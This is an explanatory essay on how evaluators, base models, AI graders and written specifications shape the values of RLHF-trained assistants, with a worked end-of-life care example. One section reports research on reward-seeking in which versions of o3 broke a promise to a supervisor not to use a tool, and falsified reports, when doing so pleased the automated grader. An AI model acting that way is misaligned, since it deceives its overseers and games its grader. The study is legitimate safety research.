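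The researchers compared words of agency, which concern individual goals, with words of communion, which concern relationships. Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher than those based on Gemma did, and communion words such as "love" and "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but one gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love".

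The team found the same difference in the underlying Llama and Gemma models, including versions trained only to predict text, so the preference existed before anyone collected judgements for the reward models. The base model supplies the starting probabilities in the formula, π_base, and also influences the reward, r, although the formula uses r to represent evaluators' choices.

Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings to see whether enough human judgements would remove the difference between them. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stabilized without closing. Across runs of different sizes, it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs or more to shrink the gap substantially. Even after 100,000 pairs, a gap remained between Qwen and each of the other two.

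Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too. The amount of data needed to override those preferences therefore depends on the method and the base model.

InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts would have produced at least 198,000 pairs, so a large general project can exceed the 100,000 mark. Specialist projects are often much smaller. PRBench, for example, has 1,100 tasks. A few hundred lawyers could teach a model to handle the contract questions they worked on, but their data might not outweigh what the base model had already learned about, say, individual freedom and obligations to others.

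Other evidence points to the base model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models' trade-offs between competing aims change during training. They found large shifts early in training, and the base model and its original training text had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. The base model may also explain Elle's results, since the reward models favoured some of the same groups as Santurkar and colleagues' base models, including people with low incomes.

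Two companies could therefore hire the same experts, ask them the same questions and still end up with assistants that have different values. Two companies whose pools of experts are skewed in different ways could also end up with similar assistants because both started from the same base model.

### A political lean from factual data

A reward model can acquire a political lean from data that contains almost no politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics.

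The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts and three sizes of base model. The facts covered science, common sense, Wikipedia entries and subjects that models often get wrong. At most about 2% of any collection was political, and they removed that material. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean usually grew with the size of the model.

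The lean varied by subject. Among the models trained on facts, it was especially strong on labour unions, but right-leaning statements about taxes and the death penalty scored higher than left-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues checked whether simple patterns of wording, such as more frequent negatives in false statements, could explain the results. These patterns probably explained the results for one collection but not for the other three, and the researchers did not settle on a cause.

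Christian and colleagues' findings suggest one possible explanation, that the base models already associated truth with some political positions. The test itself may also have contributed. GPT-3.5 wrote all 13,855 pairs of political statements, and it might have made one side sound more factual than the other.

Whatever caused the lean, nobody had asked evaluators which political statements they preferred. A left-leaning assistant is therefore weak evidence that its contractors leaned left. To show that the contractors caused the lean, a developer would have to train the same base model on judgements from a different pool and compare the results.

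### Written specifications and AI feedback

Developers can also put values into a model through written rules, which either contractors or another model apply. Chalkidis found that AI-generated feedback increasingly supplements or replaces human feedback. In one common method, a developer prompts a model to answer according to stated objectives, then trains the assistant to prefer those answers to ones produced without the objectives.

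AI feedback can outweigh a narrow majority of contractors. In an invented example, 55% of doctors prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, so the cautious answer's reward is 0.2 higher. An AI grader applying the developer's specification, which favours frankness, scores the blunt answer 0.5 higher. If training averages the two rewards, the blunt answer leads by 0.15. With β = 10 and a base model that gives both answers equally often, the assistant would give the cautious answer only 18% of the time, compared with 88% if it were trained only on the doctors' preferences.

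If 75% of the doctors had preferred the cautious answer, the assistant would still have given it about 95% of the time despite the same AI feedback. A specification can therefore cancel a slight skew more easily than a strong consensus, unless the developer gives the AI's score more weight or drops the doctors' score.

Specifications are also often too general to settle the questions on which experts disagree. Chalkidis found that all the developers he studied aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but rarely explain which should come first when these goals conflict. A doctor can't work out from a rule to be helpful and avoid harm whether to name a frightening but unlikely diagnosis. If the company doesn't decide, a contractor or an AI grader has to.

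An AI grader may have its own skew, because it began as a base model with particular tendencies and its developer probably trained it on human judgements too. If a cautious pool of doctors were replaced with a model that learned from them, much of their caution would remain, but its origin would be harder to trace. If the developer uses the same grader for every subject, its skew would also spread further than that of any one group of experts.

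A detailed specification leaves less room for the evaluators' skew. "Name every diagnosis with a probability above 5%" would settle many cases that "be helpful" does not. But someone would have to choose the 5% threshold, and the company might well ask the same doctors who evaluate the responses, so their skew could still affect the model through the specification.

### Sharing the graders' values or aiming for their approval

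A model trained by cautious doctors might learn to be cautious, or it might learn to give whatever answer it predicts its graders will reward. The two models would behave alike during training, when the graders favour caution. They would differ if the second model received information that its graders had started to favour bluntness.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test for this difference by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about what its automated grader rewards and what the company's leaders want. In one set, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the leaders prefer the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, the model is "reward-seeking", meaning that its behaviour depends on what it has learned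 about the grader's preferences.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
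|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions, even when that meant going against the company's leaders. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences in programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. The increase was uncertain on some of the tasks.

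To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The test mostly identified the right target, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The base model already leaned that way, and the researchers thought the training to please users had been too weak.

These experiments covered coding and honesty and used automated graders, so they are closer to rubric work, in which a model usually applies the experts' criteria, than to doctors choosing between answers by hand. They do not show that today's assistants treat medical or legal questions the same way, especially since the versions of o3 used in them had no safety training.

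If an assistant did treat them that way, the evaluators' skew would be less stable than the formula implies. An assistant that had learned caution itself should still be cautious with a patient when nobody is scoring the conversation. But one that had learned to seek approval might be cautious only when the question looked like a test, and might become blunt if it learned that a new project rewarded bluntness. Opinion surveys such as Santurkar and colleagues' could not distinguish the two, because both might give a researcher the cautious answer.

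## Whose judgement should count, and how could evaluators be chosen differently?

A pool of evaluators is skewed only relative to some standard. A hundred palliative-care doctors might hold views that are typical of their specialty but very different from their patients' views. Whether that matters depends on whether the developer hired them to apply its own policy, supply medical knowledge, or speak for the public.

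### Three roles for an evaluator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates these purposes into three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, evaluators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every answer. They should judge as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, they provide information the designers lack, which may be a fact, such as a safe dose, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the authority role, evaluators have the authority to decide how the model should behave because of whom they represent, and the company has a reason to comply even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A single contractor has no such authority. The group must be a random or representative sample of the population,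 and the company must agree to be bound by its decisions.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to test them | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the designers do | agreement with the designers | majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | people with the relevant knowledge | questions with established answers | usually majority vote |
| Evidence about public opinion | a representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | attention and understanding | the share who give each answer |
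| Authority | a random, representative sample | attention and understanding | a fair procedure, often majority vote |

Selecting contractors for agreement makes sense when their job is to apply decisions the company has already made. A company that has decided its chatbot should never recommend a particular clinic, for example, needs contractors who will enforce that rule. Selecting for agreement with an answer key also makes sense for factual questions, provided the key is right.

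If evaluators are supposed to reveal or represent public opinion, a hiring test that favours one side changes the proportions the developer wants to measure. Hiring ten times as many people through the same test would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

The same evaluators can provide evidence and have authority, as juries do. A jury has a claim to be obeyed both because it tends to find the truth and because the court picks its members at random. But evaluators who extend the designers' judgement cannot also have authority, because people cannot represent the public independently if the designers remove those who disagree with them. On Coyne's reading, OpenAI mainly used the InstructGPT contractors to extend its researchers' judgement, while Anthropic treated its early contractors more as independent evidence.

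Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. A doctor who is told to pick the more helpful answer may wonder whether to apply the company's idea of helpfulness, her patients' or her own. If her colleagues each decide differently, the reward model will learn from answers to different questions.

Coyne also warns that a company can misdescribe the role it has given people. A developer might say it deferred to independent doctors even though it had dropped every doctor who disagreed with its answer key. It would then appear to share responsibility for the model's advice with the medical profession while keeping nearly all the control.

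### A question about end-of-life care

Suppose an 81-year-old man with advanced lung cancer is on a ventilator. His doctors don't expect him to recover and have suggested taking him off the ventilator. His daughter asks a chatbot whether he would suffer, and whether it would be wrong to agree. A developer wants people to judge the chatbot's answers.

Whether he would suffer and how doctors can relieve breathlessness are questions of fact. The developer should recruit intensive-care and palliative-care staff, test them on questions with established answers, and usually go with the majority. If nine clinicians each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right 90% of the time. But if they all learned from the same outdated textbook and each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 27% of the time, and the developer would not discover the problem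 by checking how much they agree.

How patients and families want a chatbot to talk about dying is a matter of opinion, and the developer needs to know how much their answers vary. *End-of-life care preferences among cancer patients in Southern Thailand* found that 99% of 96 patients thought it was important to receive the full truth about their illness. It also found that 71.9% thought it was important not to be a burden to their families, while 22.9% disagreed. A majority label would record both results as "yes". A chatbot trained on those labels might raise the subject of burden with everyone, including the patients who would find it hurtful.

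The answer's length and whether it opens with condolences are matters of house style. Coyne thinks companies are entitled to decide these themselves, so contractors can apply the designers' judgement here.

The daughter's second question is the hardest. Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether withdrawing treatment can be wrong, and about whether a chatbot should offer a view. Where no independent standard settles a dispute, Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate. The company could choose a policy and accept the blame for it, or ask a representative sample of the public and commit itself to the result. Someone who believes there are moral facts to discover might prefer the evidence role even here, and would then look for people with good moral judgement. But the company would first have to decide who those people are, which is also contested.

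### Experts or a representative public?

Experts have the stronger claim where a good decision depends on knowledge. A member of the public who thinks removing a ventilator always means a painful death might vote for a rule he would reject if he knew how doctors treat breathlessness. Clinicians have also watched many families make this decision and live with it.

Public judgement can also overlook wider risks. OpenAI surveyed people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants judged individual answers without weighing risks such as mass political persuasion. The company concluded that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making larger changes.

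But knowing how to care for dying patients does not settle which values should guide that care. In *Physicians’ experiences and perceptions about withholding and withdrawal life-sustaining treatment*, a study at a Thai university hospital, all 152 doctors who had limited treatment agreed that the patient's preferences were important. Yet 54.2% of doctors saw an ethical difference between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it, so despite their shared training they were split on a question very close to the daughter's. About a quarter also considered their own legal risk, which may be reasonable for a doctor but should not affect which course a daughter chooses.

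*End-of-life decisions and opinions* surveyed staff at an Italian cancer centre. Pain relief was a main aim of care for 92.6% of them. Asked about the purpose of caring for terminally ill patients, 91% chose respect for the patient's dignity, 73.9% respect for the patient's will and 30.6% respect for life. Staff could choose several answers, so these figures don't show how they would resolve a conflict between dignity and life. But the figures do suggest that a vendor hiring ten well-qualified clinicians could get quite different priorities depending on which ten it chose.

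Selecting evaluators by credentials can also miss relevant knowledge. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Twitter images connected with gang violence in Chicago, in which people with ties to the community labelled the images very differently from trained graduate students of social work. In another study it cites, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to say wrongly that a text stated a medical relationship, because they already knew that the relationship was real. Similarly, someone who has watched a relative die in intensive care may notice that a correct answer is cruel when a specialist does not.

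Expert judgement may also be an unstable standard. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that giving a model experts' stated criteria and reasoning often improved its agreement with their judgements less than expected. The paper also raises the question of whether those judgements are stable enough to be a target.

Representative samples have their own problems. If 10% of families object to withdrawing treatment on religious grounds, they will lose every majority vote on how the chatbot discusses it. A majority could also vote for a chatbot that withholds facts. Coyne would give the public authority over whether a chatbot says who won the 2020 American presidential election or declines to answer, even though the question has an objective answer.

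For the daughter's question, it is probably best to divide the work. Clinicians would judge what the answer says about suffering and survival, and a representative group would decide, after hearing from the clinicians, whether the chatbot should take a moral position. Coyne recommends separate processes like these. They cost more than a single pool, and somebody still has to decide how much each score counts when an answer is both medically thorough and distressing.

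### The Community Alignment dataset

Community Alignment, a dataset Meta collected in 2025, is the largest public attempt to gather a wider range of judgements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset and a survey that preceded it.

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population by age, gender, education and region, and the American one also by race. Participants saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposing values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the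 other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression.

People within every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure probably overstates how unhappy people would be with the models, because it leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. Americans did so 61% of the time, and participants in India did so 35% of the time. Participants may have liked the default for its clarity or length, whatever values it expressed.

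Models give similar answers, which limits what a developer can gain by recruiting different evaluators. Evaluators can teach a model to favour one value over another only if the answers they see differ in those values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way included a traditional answer. Asking the model for four answers that reflected diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

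Deliberately varying the answers made a large difference to training. The researchers had an AI judge pick the more traditional answers and trained a small Llama model on its choices. With ordinary answers from 21 different models, the trained version beat the original on traditional values 56% of the time, according to the same judge. With varied answers from a single model, it won 81% of the time. The experiment tested only these broad values, so it is less clear how well the method would bring out, for example, doctors' disagreements about risk.

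Meta then paid 3,603 people in the same five countries $28 to $90 an hour to compare answers of this more varied kind. They made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can see where opinions divide. They were instructed to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. In Coyne's terms, they were providing evidence about public preferences.

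Even this project removed more than 350 people for repeatedly failing checks, about one for every ten who contributed. One check tested attention. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and an answer about booking a cruise. The essay is the best response whatever the evaluator's values, so this check suits the project's purpose well.

Another check is harder to reconcile with the project's aim of capturing diverse opinions. People had to explain many of their choices in writing, reviewers rated the explanations, and people who repeatedly gave poor ones had to leave. The explanations had to be in English, even when people were comparing answers in Hindi or Italian. This catches careless work and text pasted from a chatbot, but it also favours articulate people with good English. The project may therefore have selected people who readily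 put their reasons into words, much as rubric work does.

The final group did not match the populations Zhang and colleagues had aimed for. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. In India, 69% of participants were men. Education was the hardest trait to balance, and 42% of the Americans had at least some graduate education. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they warn against treating even this subset as fully representative.

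### Scoring people only on clear questions

One remedy is to judge contractors only on questions where careful people agree, as Meta's attention test did. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain mathematically why close questions make poor tests. Suppose that a contractor judges carefully a share η of the time and guesses otherwise. The chance that her choice matches an expert's is

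P(match) = ½ + ½ · c · η, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

Here *p* is the chance that a careful contractor prefers answer A, and *q* is the chance that the expert does. If both are 0.6, *c* is 0.04. A contractor who is always careful will match the expert 52% of the time, and one who always guesses will match 50% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take nearly 7,000 questions. If *p* and *q* are both 0.95, the match rates are 90.5% and 50%, and 13 questions are enough.

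Real preference data often involves close comparisons. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would require inspecting roughly 100 to 500 judgements per contractor. A company that could afford this might as well pay the experts to do the labelling. Liu and colleagues instead recommend repeating questions to see whether contractors give the same answers. Their model assumes that a careful person matches her earlier answer equally often on every question, which is optimistic for dilemmas where she is torn.

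Test questions with clear answers cost little, but they can be too easy. Someone who can tell a recipe from an essay may still miss a dangerous dose of morphine. Tests for expert work should use difficult questions that have settled answers. A vendor could ask clinicians with opposing views on end-of-life care to write the test together, and keep only the questions on which both sides give the same answer. This would take more of the clinicians' time, but would help catch contested questions that seem clear to a like-minded team.

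### Keeping records of who was left out

Outsiders can't tell whether a vendor's tests removed errors or viewpoints unless the vendor records whom it rejected and why. Díaz and colleagues proposed questions for dataset creators to answer when they publish a dataset. They include "Are there certain perspectives that should be privileged?" and "Are there certain perspectives that would be harmful to include?" The creators must then explain how they sought out or screened out those perspectives. They also say whether they selected people by demographic traits, and whether the pool includes the communities the resulting model will affect.

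Díaz and colleagues show how this might work with a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 tweets. Its creators want to prioritize people who have experienced online harassment, so they ask applicants about it. They also want to exclude members of hateful communities, so they reject anyone who doesn't label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. These clear questions test outlook as well as attention, and the creators are open about this, so readers can see the choice even if they disagree with it.

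Published research seldom comes close to this standard. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025. They used an AI model to extract the details after finding that it agreed with a carefully checked sample about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
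|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines, released with the paper | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Readers can usually find out whether the annotators were experts or crowdworkers, but not how the researchers prepared them. The true reporting rates may be lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation prominently. Researchers who didn't report training or language checks may still have done them.

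A checklist alone may not change much. In 2022, a group of leading conferences in the field introduced one that included questions for authors about annotation. Reporting had already been improving, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the improvement slowed afterwards, with no substantial jump. They can't say what would have happened without the checklist, but a vendor's customers would be wise to ask for the records as well as a completed form.

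An audit could go further and pay some of the rejected applicants to do the work. Suppose a vendor gives 100 accepted and 100 rejected doctors the same contested question, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer the cautious answer. The margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 14 points, so the gap would probably not be due to chance. At $100 an hour, an hour from all 200 doctors would cost $20,000. The vendor would also need to include questions with clear right answers, to check whether the rejected doctors were less competent or just had different judgement.

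### Recruiting by attitude as well as demographics

Community Alignment supports the earlier argument that demographic balance can leave a skew in attitudes. The researchers recorded participants' politics but did not use them to balance the sample. Among American participants, 33% placed themselves on the left and 17% on the right. In the subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, the figures were 34% and 14%. Whether this counts as a skew again depends on the standard, because the researchers aimed to match people who use generative AI, who may differ politically from the country as a whole.

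A vendor could instead recruit by the attitudes that matter for a task, such as how doctors weigh caution against candour. Or it could keep its existing pool and give some evaluators' judgements more weight. In the earlier example of 100 cautious and 50 outspoken doctors, counting each outspoken doctor's judgement twice would lower support for the cautious answer from 73% to 65%, the figure for the whole profession. This loses little precision, since the weighted result is about as reliable as one from 133 equally weighted doctors.

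Weighting requires the vendor to know how common each attitude is in the profession, which means surveying doctors who never applied. The vendor must also assume that the outspoken doctors who signed up resemble those who did not. If no doctor who strongly objects to AI signs up, weighting cannot represent their opinions.

The law restricts both approaches, as OpenAI found when it hired InstructGPT's contractors. American law forbids racial discrimination in making contracts as well as in employment, and some jurisdictions, including Washington, DC, also protect political affiliation. In the European Union, companies may use data on political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin only under narrow conditions. Weighting answers after hiring should raise fewer objections than refusing people work, but it still requires this data. A company might avoid some of this difficulty by having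 an independent survey firm question a separate sample, as Meta did with YouGov, and checking its paid pool against the results.

Recording contractors' backgrounds also puts their privacy at risk. A file that lists a contractor as a female Muslim neurosurgeon in her sixties from a small state may identify her even without her name. Díaz and colleagues warn that including marginalized people in a dataset can exploit them if nobody considers how others will use the data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that researchers should not respond to calls for better reporting by collecting sensitive details they don't need. For end-of-life care, a short confidential questionnaire about medical risk would be more useful to the developer, and less intrusive, than a record of a contractor's religion.

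### Keeping disagreement in the data

If doctors split 60 to 40 on a question of values, a developer can record the split instead of only the majority view. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried something similar with rubrics. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers to contested questions. They also rated six suggested criteria for each question from −10 to +10 and could add their own.

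The full dataset averages 15.4 criteria per question, and some of them conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, under one criterion the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and under another it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per question. OpenAI acknowledges that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

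Keeping the extra criteria made little difference to the scores. When the researchers used both versions to score new answers, the two rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs. Each version was right a little over 60% of the time when predicting which of two answers an individual would prefer. One reason may be that the full version's score adds up everyone's criteria, so opposing views partly cancel out. Another may be that all the new answers were versions of one that the crowd already liked, so they differed little on the minority criteria. A record of dissent affects a model only if the developer uses it in training, for instance by building separate reward models for people with different priorities.

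Before scoring began, Hitzig and colleagues used AI classifiers to remove unusable criteria, including those that were "excessively subjective". This also removed some dissent. Many of these criteria were probably useless, but the classifiers might also have removed Dr Ellis's demand that the advice suit this particular man.

The main objection to keeping disagreement is that it can also keep mistakes. If two doctors in ten misread a dosage table, a model that learned to match the spread of their answers would give the wrong dose a fifth of the time. A developer should therefore settle factual disputes before training and keep the range of answers only for disputes about values. People may disagree, though, about whether a dispute is factual. Two doctors who differ over whether an unconscious patient can suffer may each believe the other has the facts wrong. A developer could then ask both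 for their evidence and keep the disagreement until someone resolves it.

### Paying experts to dispute a rubric

Qualified experts often list different criteria for the same task, so a vendor could pay a second expert to argue against the first one's rubric. Ordinary reviewers mostly look for errors and unclear wording, but this critic would look for things a good answer could contain that the rubric doesn't reward, and for criteria a reasonable colleague would reject. For the daughter's question, the critic might object that a rubric gives eight points for describing the medical options and none for asking what her father would have wanted.

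At the rates that *LexRubric*'s legal experts earned, hiring a critic for every one of PRBench's 1,100 tasks would cost a moderate amount, between about $49,000 and $81,000. The vendor should pay critics per review, because a bonus for each objection would encourage trivial ones. It should also keep objections that the task's author rejects, or the critic will have little effect on contested items.

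No experiment seems to have compared models trained with and without such critics. CoVal shows that people without special training can write opposing criteria, but *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* gives reason to expect that written objections will capture only part of an expert's judgement. Preference comparisons by the same critic could record some of the rest.

### Public input to written rules

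Developers can also consult the public about the rules a model must follow, before contractors or AI graders apply them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an early example involving researchers at Anthropic, chose a target population, gathered principles from the public, then trained a model to follow them and evaluated it.

OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec compared the Spec with public views indirectly. More than 1,000 people ranked answers to sensitive questions, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% partly reflects how that model applied the Spec, and earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it did so.

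OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested and rejected or postponed others after an internal review. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. In Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence about opinion, and the company kept the authority. That arrangement is fine if the company describes it accurately, and OpenAI listed legitimacy among the study's limitations. It has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

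To give the public real authority, a company would need to recruit a representative sample and promise, before the vote, to follow the result within stated limits. It might exclude illegal or dangerous rules but accept whatever the group decides about moral advice to families. Recruiting such a group and giving it time to hear from doctors, patients and clergy would cost far more than an online survey. If the group voted for neutrality, contractors and AI graders would still have to decide whether it is neutral to tell the daughter that many families choose to withdraw treatment.
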